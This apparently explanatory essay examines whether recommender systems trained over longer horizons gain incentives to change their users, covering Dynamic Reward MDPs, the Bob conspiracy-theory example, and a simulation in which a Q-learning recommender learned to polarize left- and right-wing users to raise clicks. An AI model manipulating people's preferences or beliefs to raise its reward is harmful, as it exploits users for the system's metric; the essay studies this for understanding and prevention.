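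This comparison calls for caution because it may mix different kinds of people. Heavy users might have 30-minute sessions and return after 4 hours, while light users have 5-minute sessions and return after two days. Longer sessions would then go with faster returns, even if lengthening a session would not bring anyone back sooner. Free time could produce the same pattern within one person, since someone at home with a cold has long sessions and short gaps between them.

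Even if longer sessions caused faster returns, that wouldn't show why users came back. A satisfying session might make someone want another, but a long compulsive session might also strengthen the urge to check again. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, impulse should be strongest in very quick returns, so a wait that is a few hours shorter is weak evidence of lasting satisfaction.

In Pinterest's randomized tests, rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots later in the session raised visits with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%. This is good evidence that the reward brings users back, but these tests, too, measured only use, not what users thought of it.

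Another of its tests shows that the same behaviour can mean different things for different people. Engineers penalized Pins that they expected people to open and abandon within one second. Overall results in the main feed improved, but retention worsened among less frequent users. Lowering the threshold to half a second for those users solved the problem.

### Evidence that could separate satisfaction from habit

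One test based on Kleinberg's model is to ask people to rate a session after it ends and compare the ratings across session lengths. Among long enough sessions, expected utility rises with length if *q* is greater than *p*, because a long session then usually means the user stayed interested. It falls with length if *p* is greater than *q*, because the extra time then comes mostly from impulse. If the longest sessions get the worst ratings, the company can see a problem that it could not detect from session length alone.

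A second check is to ask people how much time they want to spend and compare that with the time they actually spend. In the third row of the table, the user wanted five items and consumed nine. The gap is a poor target to minimize because it is zero for anyone who never opens the app.

Detecting habit requires asking users about their experience well after the moment of use. A company could randomly assign a new ranking and, some weeks later, ask both groups whether they are glad of the time they spent and would choose the same amount again. If both return visits and this later endorsement rise, satisfaction is the more likely explanation, but if only return visits rise, habit or impulse is more likely. The survey would have to include people who have left, because those who most regretted their use may be among them. Turning off notifications for a random subset of users would also show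 how many visits depend on a prompt. Economists have run related experiments in which people limit their own use.

Users who endorse a service are still judging it after having used it. Alice, who asked her assistant to keep her off fast food and ended up content to eat it, would have sincerely endorsed her new diet. To detect a case like hers, researchers would have to record what people wanted before they started using the service and follow a comparable group that the system had not influenced in the same way.

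## Does a longer horizon reward changing the user?

The assistant that soothed Alice into enjoying fast food scored well on its training objective because she had become easier to please. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar argument about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). A feed trained to maximize clicks can find items that a user already likes to click on, or change the user so that clicks are easier to get.

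Russell was mainly concerned with predictability. A feed can get more clicks from a predictable user. Suppose a woman's mood switches at random between politics and cooking. She clicks on 30% of the posts that suit her mood and 5% of the others. A feed that can't tell which mood she is in gets clicks on 17.5% of its posts, whichever topic it picks. If she lost interest in cooking and wanted politics every evening, the feed would get 30%, even though she enjoyed political posts no more than before. In his 2021 Reith Lectures, reviewed in the New Statesman (2021), Russell said that "users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable". If so, a feed could gain clicks by making people's views more extreme.

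Russell claimed both that this incentive exists and that real feeds had already changed users because of it. The second claim is much harder to establish. Extreme political posts may get many clicks the evening they appear, so a feed optimized only for immediate clicks could promote them just as heavily, and people's views might harden as a side effect. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed articles warning of addictive recommenders and filter bubbles and found them unconvincing. He added that people who had studied the topic in depth tended to see different problems.

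Mathematics can settle whether the incentive exists in a given model, and the answer depends on the horizon.

### A model in which the judge can change

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one fixed function scores every outcome. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, replace it with a family of functions, one for each user state θ, and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP. Two parts of the model change:

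- the **transition** *p*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) now gives the probability of the next user state as well as the next external state, so an action can change the person;
- the **reward** *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that a person in user state θ gives to an action and its result.

A person in one state can also evaluate what happens to them in another. For example, a sober person may have firm views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk. A model that added θ to the ordinary state and kept a single reward function could not represent those views.

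The central objective in this model is the sum of real-time rewards over a horizon of *H* steps:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly maximize the sum of a user's scores over time, where she scores each step according to her preferences at that time. A click in June reflects her preferences in June, regardless of what she would have thought of it in January. This reading treats a click as a judgement, which is a generous assumption for the reasons given earlier.

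In the model, a policy influences the user if it changes the probabilities of the user's states from what they would be under an inaction policy, in which the system always does nothing. An influence incentive exists when every policy that maximizes the objective influences the user. If even one of these policies does not, there is no incentive.

This definition makes influence much broader than manipulation. It includes side effects that bring the system no reward. A music service might play jazz because a listener already enjoys it, and the listener might grow fonder of jazz as a result. If all the best policies involve playing jazz, the service has an influence incentive, even if the stronger taste never leads to more listening. The definition can also include changes of belief, such as a reader learning that a site's headlines are misleading. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to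 call a pure change of belief a change in someone's reward function, but they allow it because methods that infer what people want from their behaviour can't reliably separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases.

Comparing a feed with inaction is awkward because a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change what counts as influence.

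### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system has one user, Bob. At each step it either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100.

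Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step therefore costs 100 once, while he still objects, and earns 100 at every later step. The totals are:

| Horizon (steps) | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over *H* steps, inaction yields a total reward of 10*H* and influence yields 100*H* − 200, so influence yields more when the horizon is at least three steps. If rewards are instead discounted over an infinite horizon, influence yields more when the discount factor γ exceeds 0.55, an effective horizon of about 2.2 steps.

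The real-time total conceals how strongly the two versions of Bob disagree. Each of them can score both plans from start to finish, and over three steps the scores are:

| Plan | Natural Bob's score | Conspiracy theorist's score | Real-time sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always influence | −300 | 300 | 100 |

No plan is best by both standards. The real-time sum scores each moment only by the standard Bob holds at that moment, and the system controls which standard that is.

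Most readers will side with the natural Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that the rewards alone don't justify that choice. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energized, she is glad of them and wants them even for times when she will be tired again. The states, actions and rewards are identical to Bob's, so influencing her also yields more total reward from the third step on. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana, although someone who thinks she has a right to an evening on the couch may call it paternalistic. An objective based only on the rewards gives the same result in both cases, so changing the horizon can't make it protect Bob and still help Diana.

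Even if the scores are right, 100 beating 30 shows that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if a point from one version of him is worth the same as a point from the other. Suppose we divide all the conspiracy theorist's scores by 20. He still ranks every option the same way, but each later step of influence now scores only 5, which never catches up with the 10 for inaction. The best policy depends on the exchange rate between the two versions' points, and we can't learn that rate from how either version ranks the options. A company that maximizes clicks sets the rate without having to think about it, because it counts every click as one.

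If Bob truly dreaded years of conspiracy theories, he might also score the first one far below −100. At −1,000,000, influencing him would take more than 11,000 steps to produce a higher total score. But the conspiracy-theorist Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the natural Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the bidding has no natural end.

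### When both versions of the user object

An example in the paper's appendix comes closer to Russell's point about making people easier to satisfy. In her original state, a user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In her changed state, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states.

A system with a horizon of one step leaves the user alone, because doing nothing earns 5 and influencing her earns 0. Over two steps, doing nothing both times earns 10, while influencing her first and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25. The longer horizon makes influence optimal even though neither version of her would choose it. The changed user gives every option 20 more points, so she ranks them as she did before. The equivalent in a feed would be someone who has become more likely to tap on whatever appears, without liking any of it better than the alternatives.

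A system could also steer people's tastes towards whatever is easiest to supply. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which a human and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate. Suppose the human enjoys delivering plates, and people come to like a task more by doing it. The robot can block the way to the plates until the human gives up and starts carrying onions. A human who has come to enjoy delivering onions has three enjoyable deliveries per soup instead of one, so the sum of real-time rewards goes up.

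### The general result

Bob's case rests on a handful of made-up scores, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem for a wider class of settings. It has these conditions:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and every action has one certain result;
- the user has two possible states, the original and the changed one;
- only an influence action, taken at a point that the system can reach, moves the user to the changed state;
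- the user can never return to the original state.

Let *r̄*<sub>changed</sub> be the highest long-run average reward per step that the system can earn after the change. Let *r̄*<sub>original</sub> be the highest average available to a system that never causes it. In both cases the user scores each step in their current state. The theorem says that

$$\bar r_{\text{changed}} > \bar r_{\text{original}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every optimal policy changes the user, once } H \text{ is large enough.}$$

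The system may lose some reward while changing the user, but that loss is fixed, whereas the gain continues at every step afterwards. Suppose a feed loses 60 clicks turning a casual viewer into a nightly one, because it spends weeks showing items the viewer doesn't yet like, and then gains an extra half a click per day. It recovers the loss after 120 days. If the loss were larger or the daily gain smaller, recovery would take longer but would still happen.

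The conditions are sufficient for an influence incentive but not necessary. Bob's example violates the last condition, because he recovers as soon as the system does nothing, yet influencing him still increases the total reward. Real people often recover too. The theorem doesn't cover tastes that fade unless the feed keeps reinforcing them. The system then has to keep giving up reward to maintain the change, and the gain may no longer make up for the loss.

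The proof also doesn't specify how large *H* must be. If the gain in the viewing example were a hundredth of a click per day, the feed would need a horizon of more than 16 years, which no company uses. The proof doesn't involve learning either. It compares the best policies available, which a real algorithm might never find.

The theorem concerns whether changing the user increases reward, and a change that does so need not be harmful. A streaming service that teaches someone to love opera can satisfy the inequality as easily as a game that makes someone compulsive, because in both cases the changed person generates more reward than the original one would have. Distinguishing the two cases requires a standard of user value from outside the model, such as what the person wanted beforehand or would endorse on reflection.

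### Three effects of looking further ahead

Some earlier researchers recommended keeping systems myopic to remove the incentive to influence people, while Minmin Chen, who worked on YouTube's recommender, suggested that a longer horizon would remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects that can occur together in one system.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a change in the user takes at least 20 steps, a system trained on a 10-step horizon can't complete it during training and is never rewarded for it. This limit applies to good influence, such as teaching someone a difficult subject over 20 lessons, and to bad influence, such as building a gambling habit over 20 evenings.

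A longer horizon also makes more of the system's possible influence on the user worthwhile. Changing a user takes steps that the system could have spent on items the user already liked. Bob's system can convert him in a single step, but the conversion isn't worthwhile until the third. The theorem describes this effect.

The remaining effect favours longer horizons, because they take delayed losses into account. In the formal clickbait example, a misleading item scores higher than news with a trusting user but leaves the user disillusioned. With scores invented for illustration, a trusting user gives news 5 and clickbait 8, a disillusioned user gives news 1 and clickbait 0, and one round of news restores trust. A myopic system shows clickbait to a trusting user and news to a disillusioned one, so it alternates between the two and averages 4.5 per step, less than the 5 it would get from news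 alone. A system with a two-step horizon starts with news, because that can score 5 + 8 = 13, while starting with clickbait scores at most 8 + 1 = 9.

But that 13 comes from news followed by clickbait. The clickbait would do its damage at a third step, which the plan leaves out. Longer plans have the same flaw, with news at every step except the last. Whether users see that final clickbait depends on how the system applies its horizon. If it makes a new plan at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, it never reaches the last step of a plan, so it shows only news. But if training treats each evening's session as a separate episode, it doesn't count any damage the evening's last item does to later sessions. A system that could predict when people were about to stop would still have an incentive to finish with clickbait, however many steps the session contained.

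### Influence that pays only for a while

These effects can make one kind of influence optimal at some horizons but not at shorter or longer ones. In an example from the appendix, the system chooses inaction or influence at the start and cannot switch. Inaction gives a reward of 1 at every step. Influence gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps, after which the user has changed. The reward is then 9 and falls by 1 at each later step.

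| Horizon (steps) | Inaction | Influence | Status of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 | impossible |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | possible but unprofitable |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | unprofitable |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | optimal |
| 11 | 11 | 25 | optimal |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | optimal |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | unprofitable again |

At a horizon of one step the system can take the influence action, but the user hasn't changed by the time the horizon ends. From the second step onwards, the total for influence is −20 plus the rewards that follow the change. For horizons above two steps, this comes to

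$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + \tfrac{23}{2}H - 41,$$

which exceeds the *H* points from inaction only when *H* is between 6 and 15.

A puzzle game could produce this pattern, with each step lasting a week. For two weeks the game sends a casual player repeated reminders to keep up a daily streak, which irritate her. Then she starts playing eagerly, but her enthusiasm wanes week by week until the streak is a chore she resents. A company would drop the reminders if it judged them over 4 weeks, keep them if it judged them over 12, and drop them if it judged them over 20. Lengthening the horizon would first introduce the problem and then remove it, so a successful trial at one horizon is little evidence of what would happen at another.

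Carroll and colleagues list a dozen such sequences, including one in which influence is optimal over short and long horizons but not in between. They also construct a contrived case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one, though they think real cases will rarely switch more than a few times. They expect many kinds of influence to be impossible at first, then possible but suboptimal, and finally optimal at every longer horizon. If they are right, no further increase in the horizon would remove those kinds of influence.

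### Removing clickbait and admitting addiction

A real feed can influence people in many ways at once, each with its own horizon thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender with two kinds of influence. Clickbait increases its reward at a horizon of one step but stops doing so as the horizon grows. Encouraging addictive use takes time, so it is impossible at one step but becomes possible and then optimal at longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon to remove clickbait could therefore create an incentive to encourage addiction, and shortening it again could bring clickbait back.

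An intermediate horizon might avoid rewarding either clickbait or habit formation, depending on which threshold comes first. In the earlier constructed comparison of two feeds, the honest feed overtook the clickbait feed in total clicks at the 24th session. Suppose that habit formation increased total clicks only over horizons longer than 90 sessions. Any horizon between 24 and 90 sessions would then favour honest headlines without rewarding habit formation. If habit formation increased total clicks over any horizon longer than 15 sessions, no horizon would avoid both problems.

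Even where a safe range exists, it may not suit every user, because some people open the app far more often than others. A single two-month horizon would still reward clickbait for a weekly visitor, who would have had only about nine sessions by then. Someone who opened the app four times a day would already be far into the range where habit formation is rewarded.

The addiction case is a thought experiment, and Carroll and colleagues leave open whether recommenders now in use discover harmful strategies of this kind.

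## Do learning algorithms find strategies that change users?

Even when there is an incentive to influence users, a learning algorithm may not find a strategy that does so. Training starts from a poor policy and improves it by trying recommendations and recording the rewards, so a strategy that loses clicks at first and gains them later is hard to find. In one simulation of political news, an algorithm did find such a strategy. The study used diagrams of incentives to define this kind of strategy.

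### Drawing an incentive

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker can observe whatever the arrow comes from. Any other arrow means that one thing affects another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a recommender this way in *Agent Incentives*, with arrows leading from posts to clicks both directly and through the user's opinions.

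A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X*, such as the user's opinions, if its influence on *X* makes a difference to its expected reward under every optimal policy. In symbols,

$$E[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}] \neq E[U \mid \text{pa}]$$

Here *U* is the reward and pa is what the system observes before it decides. *U*<sub>*X*<sub>*d*</sub></sub> is the reward if *X* took the value that some decision *d* would have given it, with the system's actual decision unchanged.

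Suppose, with invented numbers, that a political post agitates a user, who then clicks on it with probability 0.3. She would click on the same post with probability 0.2 if she were in the calmer mood that an apolitical post produces. If she clicks on apolitical posts with probability only 0.15, the system gets the most clicks by showing the political post, and a third of that post's clicks come from the agitation. The system therefore has an incentive to control her mood. It would have no such incentive if her mood didn't affect her clicks, however much the posts agitated her. This kind of incentive is narrower than the influence incentive of Carroll and colleagues, which includes side effects that bring no reward.

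Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the reward. When there is such a path, the incentive exists for some possible strengths of the effects, but not necessarily for the real ones. The diagram would be the same whether a change of opinion doubled clicks or barely increased them.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

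*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies these diagrams to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. In one example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because her friends are in the cover photos. The service has identical records for both, but only the first is likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable, θ<sup>T</sup>, for the interests and opinions behind the clicks. Recommendations can change θ<sup>T</sup>, which affects later clicks and so the reward.

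Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can change θ<sup>T</sup> and could gain reward by doing so, even if no system ever learns to do it. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

This definition of exploitation also covers some behaviour that most people would welcome. Suppose a system stops showing clickbait because clickbait makes users distrust headlines. The system meets the definition because the same training would have kept the clickbait if recommendations couldn't affect trust. Two training runs could also differ in some state by chance.

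Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as tampering with transitions rather than with the reward function. The reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click. A system would tamper with that rule if it made its own software count scrolling past a post as a click. Changing the user leaves the rule alone but makes clicks more likely, and in a Markov decision process those probabilities are part of the transitions.

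This matters because several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity they protect doesn't affect what the system observes. A recommender can't satisfy that assumption, since it learns from clicks, which depend on the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues include the user's changing preferences in the reward, but they model how a person judges what she sees, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the rule the company wrote.

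### Thirty political articles

In the simulation, a recommender shows one user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns one point per click, with γ = 0.999. It observes only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked on. The five types of user start with these click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
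|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and no click probability can exceed 0.75. This effect is a greatly simplified version of a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

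They trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated total future reward for every action in every state and updates the estimates after each step. They chose it over the neural-network version that industry would use because the tabular method provably converges to the best policy. Strictly, that proof requires the state to contain everything relevant to the future, but the recommender's counts leave out the order of the clicks.

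Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the episode on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. With the centrist user, the recommender skipped the polarizing phase and followed the user's initial preferences. The same phases appeared with new left- and right-wing users it hadn't been trained on.

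### What the simulation leaves open

A constructed example shows why the strategy works. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the strong left user's left-wing click probability by exactly 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Starting with seven right-wing articles would get only 0.7 clicks from those seven, but it would raise her left-wing click probability to the 0.75 cap. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, would then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95.

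The centrist result follows from the design, because the polarization effect applies only to left- and right-wing users. It is still a useful check that the recommender polarized only the users it could affect. A better check would be to retrain the recommender with the effect switched off. The definition of exploitation requires this comparison, but Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report one. Even so, without the effect there would be little reason to show right-wing articles to someone already known to be left-wing, so tampering is by far the most likely explanation.

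Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude baseline that picked sources at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever had the best click rate so far. Its total reward was similar to the trained policy's. They find this worrying because training kept converging on the tampering policy even though another policy did about as well. The result could also mean that deliberate tampering added little reward.

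However, the baseline polarizes people by accident. Its ten random picks include an average of 3.3 articles from the opposing side. In the constructed example, these would raise the strong left user's click probability from 0.40 to about 0.56. If the baseline then settled on the left-wing source, it would get about 13 clicks, more than the 12 it would get by showing her left-wing articles throughout. Its reward therefore doesn't measure how well a system would do if it left users unchanged.

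Kasirzadeh and Evans did not vary the number of recommendations or γ, and they left longer episodes to future work. Their study therefore shows tampering at one horizon, but not how tampering changes with the horizon. In the constructed example, starting with a right-wing article yields more reward only in episodes of nine or more recommendations, but a different polarization factor would change that threshold.

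The simulated users could not leave, and their polarization never faded, so tampering earned more clicks than it would with many real people. The result shows that a simple algorithm rewarded only for clicks can find a manipulative strategy when its environment contains one, but not how often real environments do. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. This tests deliberate misuse, not whether a system would find a manipulative strategy without such rewards.

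### Simulations that compare horizons

*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) compares a myopic recommender with one that plans ahead. Both send the same item to everyone. Items and opinions are positions on a scale from 0 to 1, and users engage less with items further from their own opinion. The myopic recommender always shows the average of current opinions. The planner also takes into account how opinions will change, and it knows exactly how they do, which no real company does. Even so, it did not clearly outperform the myopic one.

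An example with two invented viewers who never talk to each other shows why planning may add so little in this model. The stubborn viewer starts at 0, and her final opinion is 80% her starting view and 20% what she is shown. The suggestible viewer starts at 1, with weights of 40% and 60%. The myopic recommender settles on items at 0.33, which moves the suggestible viewer to 0.60. The planner settles on items at 0.20, which moves him to 0.52, because his opinion shifts more easily than hers. Planning reduces the loss of engagement by only 10%, and most of the change in his opinion happens without it.

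*Innovation diffusion dynamics toward long-term behavioral shifts* (2025) compares horizons of 5 and 20 steps, though for a policy that spends a limited budget nudging people towards a new technology. Under one model of opinion, support fades once the money runs out, so the policy with the longer horizon spent more cautiously. Under the study's own model it did not, so the effect of the horizon depended on how lasting the modelled influence was.

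Newer simulations use language models as users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a profile and a memory of past choices, and periodically has the user reflect on its accumulated experience. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reviews other studies of this kind, which compare recommendation algorithms, platform interventions and levels of personalization. None of these studies appears to have varied the optimization horizon. A study that did would be valuable because researchers would not have to write the polarization effect into the users, although language models may not react to a feed as people do.

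### What discovery takes on a real platform

YouTube was using reinforcement learning for recommendations by 2019, but *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes such methods as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. A system that used reinforcement learning at scale would face several obstacles to finding a strategy that changes users slowly.

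A learning algorithm has to try a strategy that changes users, or something close to it, before it can learn that the strategy works. Exploration on real users costs money and annoys people, so researchers often train algorithms in simulators instead. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses a simulator built from logged behaviour, in which users can drop out. An algorithm trained this way can learn only about effects that the simulator reproduces, so if the simulated users' tastes never change, it can't learn to change them.

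Exploration can also use up the time when people are easiest to influence. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) models a population as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each preference. Each recommendation adds a ball of the item's colour if the user likes the item, and of the other colour if not. With ten balls split evenly, one addition raises a colour's share from 50% to 54.5%, but with a thousand balls the share rises only to 50.05%. The paper's algorithms still learn to steer the population with a modest loss in performance, but they are explicitly designed to steer and are given each user's type before choosing.

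The best policy in this model sometimes resembles the one in the political simulation. Suppose the system's goal is to create more jazz fans, and existing fans like a jazz track 50% of the time and a metal track 20% of the time. Playing metal is then the better choice, because the fans usually dislike it and so it adds a jazz ball with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for playing jazz.

The system must also work out which recommendations caused a change that took weeks. In a synthetic task in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each action has effects spread over up to 28 steps, and many methods already fail at that length. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) estimates that recommendations can influence users over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. The long-term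 effect of any single recommendation is then tiny compared with differences in immediate reward.

Mladenov and colleagues give an example with two kinds of item. "Chocolate" gets more engagement now but lowers the user's satisfaction, while "kale" gets less engagement now but raises satisfaction. Satisfaction is hidden from the system and affects all later engagement. Kale has more long-run value when satisfaction is low, and chocolate has more once satisfaction is high enough, so the best policy raises satisfaction with kale before switching to chocolate. When they added noise and ran Q-learning ten times, the estimated values of the two items were nearly indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels, and the resulting policies were extremely poor.

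Their remedy is to make the system repeat the same kind of recommendation for several steps, so that small effects accumulate. As an invented example, suppose one post changes a user's clicks over the next month by 0.1, while users' monthly totals have a standard deviation of 100. Detecting that effect would take about 16 million users in each group, by the sample-size formula used earlier. If the effects of 100 such posts simply added up, about 1,600 users in each group would be enough.

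This remedy would help a system discover that clickbait drives people away, but it could equally help it discover that a nightly routine brings them back. Noise hides both effects, so a system too weak to learn manipulation may also fail to deliver the promised benefits of a longer horizon.

Companies often avoid the problem by rewarding early signs of a later outcome. *DMRL* (2026) describes an advertising system that predicts long-term reward from short-term signals, because the real reward often arrives days later. Wang and colleagues built rewards from such signs at Pinterest, adding up actions only until the session ends. A recommender trained on these rewards doesn't have to connect tonight's posts with next month's visits, because the engineers have already made that connection. If a habit-forming behaviour were among the signs they chose, the system would learn to encourage it without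 planning beyond the session.

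## Does a short horizon keep a system from changing its users?

If a longer horizon can reward a system for changing people, one precaution is to keep the horizon short. A myopic recommender isn't rewarded for what a user does later, so it can't benefit from giving up a click tonight to make her more likely to click next month. With accurate data on users' click rates, it would never show left-wing users right-wing articles that they were less likely to click than others, as the trained recommender did in the political news simulation.

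Myopia also spares designers from defining manipulation. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider it intractable to assign a suitable reward to every strategy a system might use. Controlling the system's incentives can discourage whole classes of strategies, such as ones that rely on manipulating preferences, even if nobody knows what those strategies would look like.

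But myopia removes only the incentive for influence that is rewarded after the current step, so it doesn't stop clickbait, which is rewarded immediately. Its effect also depends on the choice of label. If a one-step system ranks videos by whether the user comes back within seven days, its reward reflects anything a video does to her during that week that affects whether she returns.

A system can also change people without any incentive to do so, like the music service that made a jazz listener fonder of jazz. The change is a side effect if the service would have played the same tracks even if they had no effect on the listener's taste. It is a rewarded effect if the service played them because keener fans listen more. A short horizon removes the reward for later effects but does not prevent side effects.

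### Interests that run away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied how far such side effects can go. They represent a user's interest in an item, or a category of items, by a number μ that is positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. Interest "degenerates" if it drifts without limit from where it started. In the simplest version, each showing of the item changes her interest by a fixed rule:

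$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

Here *k* is how strongly her current interest feeds back on itself, and *b* is a constant push. If *k* is between −2 and 0, her interest settles at −*b*/*k*. If *k* is above 0, her interest grows exponentially unless it starts at that value. If *k* is below −2, it swings back and forth more and more widely. For example, with *b* = 0 and a starting interest of 1, a *k* of 0.02 brings her interest to 7.2 after 100 showings, while a *k* of −0.02 brings it down to 0.13.

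Real reactions vary, so Jiang and colleagues also prove a result that allows for chance. Apart from a technical continuity condition, it requires that:

- no single showing moves interest by more than some fixed amount;
- above some threshold a showing always has a chance of raising interest, and below it a chance of lowering it;
- once interest is high enough, a showing raises it on average by at least a fixed amount, and once it is low enough, a showing lowers it on average by at least a fixed amount.

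If the system keeps showing the item forever, the user's interest in it grows or shrinks without limit with probability one. These conditions concern the user, not the recommender's objective, so they apply to a myopic system too.

In their simulation, a recommender chooses five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicks on each with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−μ</sup>), where μ is her interest in that item. A click changes μ by a small step, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. With a step of 0.01, an item she clicks on 73% of the time at first would reach about 83% after 100 showings and 91% after 200. One that starts at 27% would fall to about 17% and then 9%.

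The steps range from −0.01 to 0.01. The paper states that interest in every item runs away, but this can be true only of items with a positive step. If the step is negative, clicking lowers the user's interest and pulls it back towards the middle.

Two of the simulated recommenders allow a direct comparison of horizons. The myopic one is given the user's exact interests and always shows the five items she currently likes most. The long-run one maximizes clicks over time by showing the five items whose appeal grows fastest with clicks, even if she doesn't like them much yet. Her interests drifted fastest by far under the long-run recommender. The myopic one caused the next fastest drift, ahead of two learning algorithms that used some of their recommendations to explore. Even random recommendations caused some drift, though it was the slowest.

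Myopia therefore slowed the drift in this model but did not stop it. Jiang and colleagues found that the best remedies were continual random exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to appear too often. A video service gets new videos every minute, but if the relevant "item" is a category such as celebrity gossip, new videos don't add to the supply.

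It is unclear how many real interests behave like this. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) calls the evidence for these phenomena mixed and says that almost every paper defines them differently. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* adds that someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its later videos more predictably even though their preferences haven't changed. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, that discovery and a real change of taste would both appear as a rise in μ.

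### A long horizon from selection

Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee a myopic system either. Engineers sometimes train many copies of a model and keep the best performers, and this selection can favour behaviour that no copy's own objective rewards. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

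They were looking for what they call auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender, for example, might change what users like or which people use the service. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the algorithm doesn't act on it.

In one test, each learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

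| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and takes away a full point at the next step. The learners have γ = 0, so they should defect, and frequent cooperation is a sign that later rewards are affecting their behaviour. In a feed, the equivalent of cooperating would be giving up half a click tonight for a whole click tomorrow.

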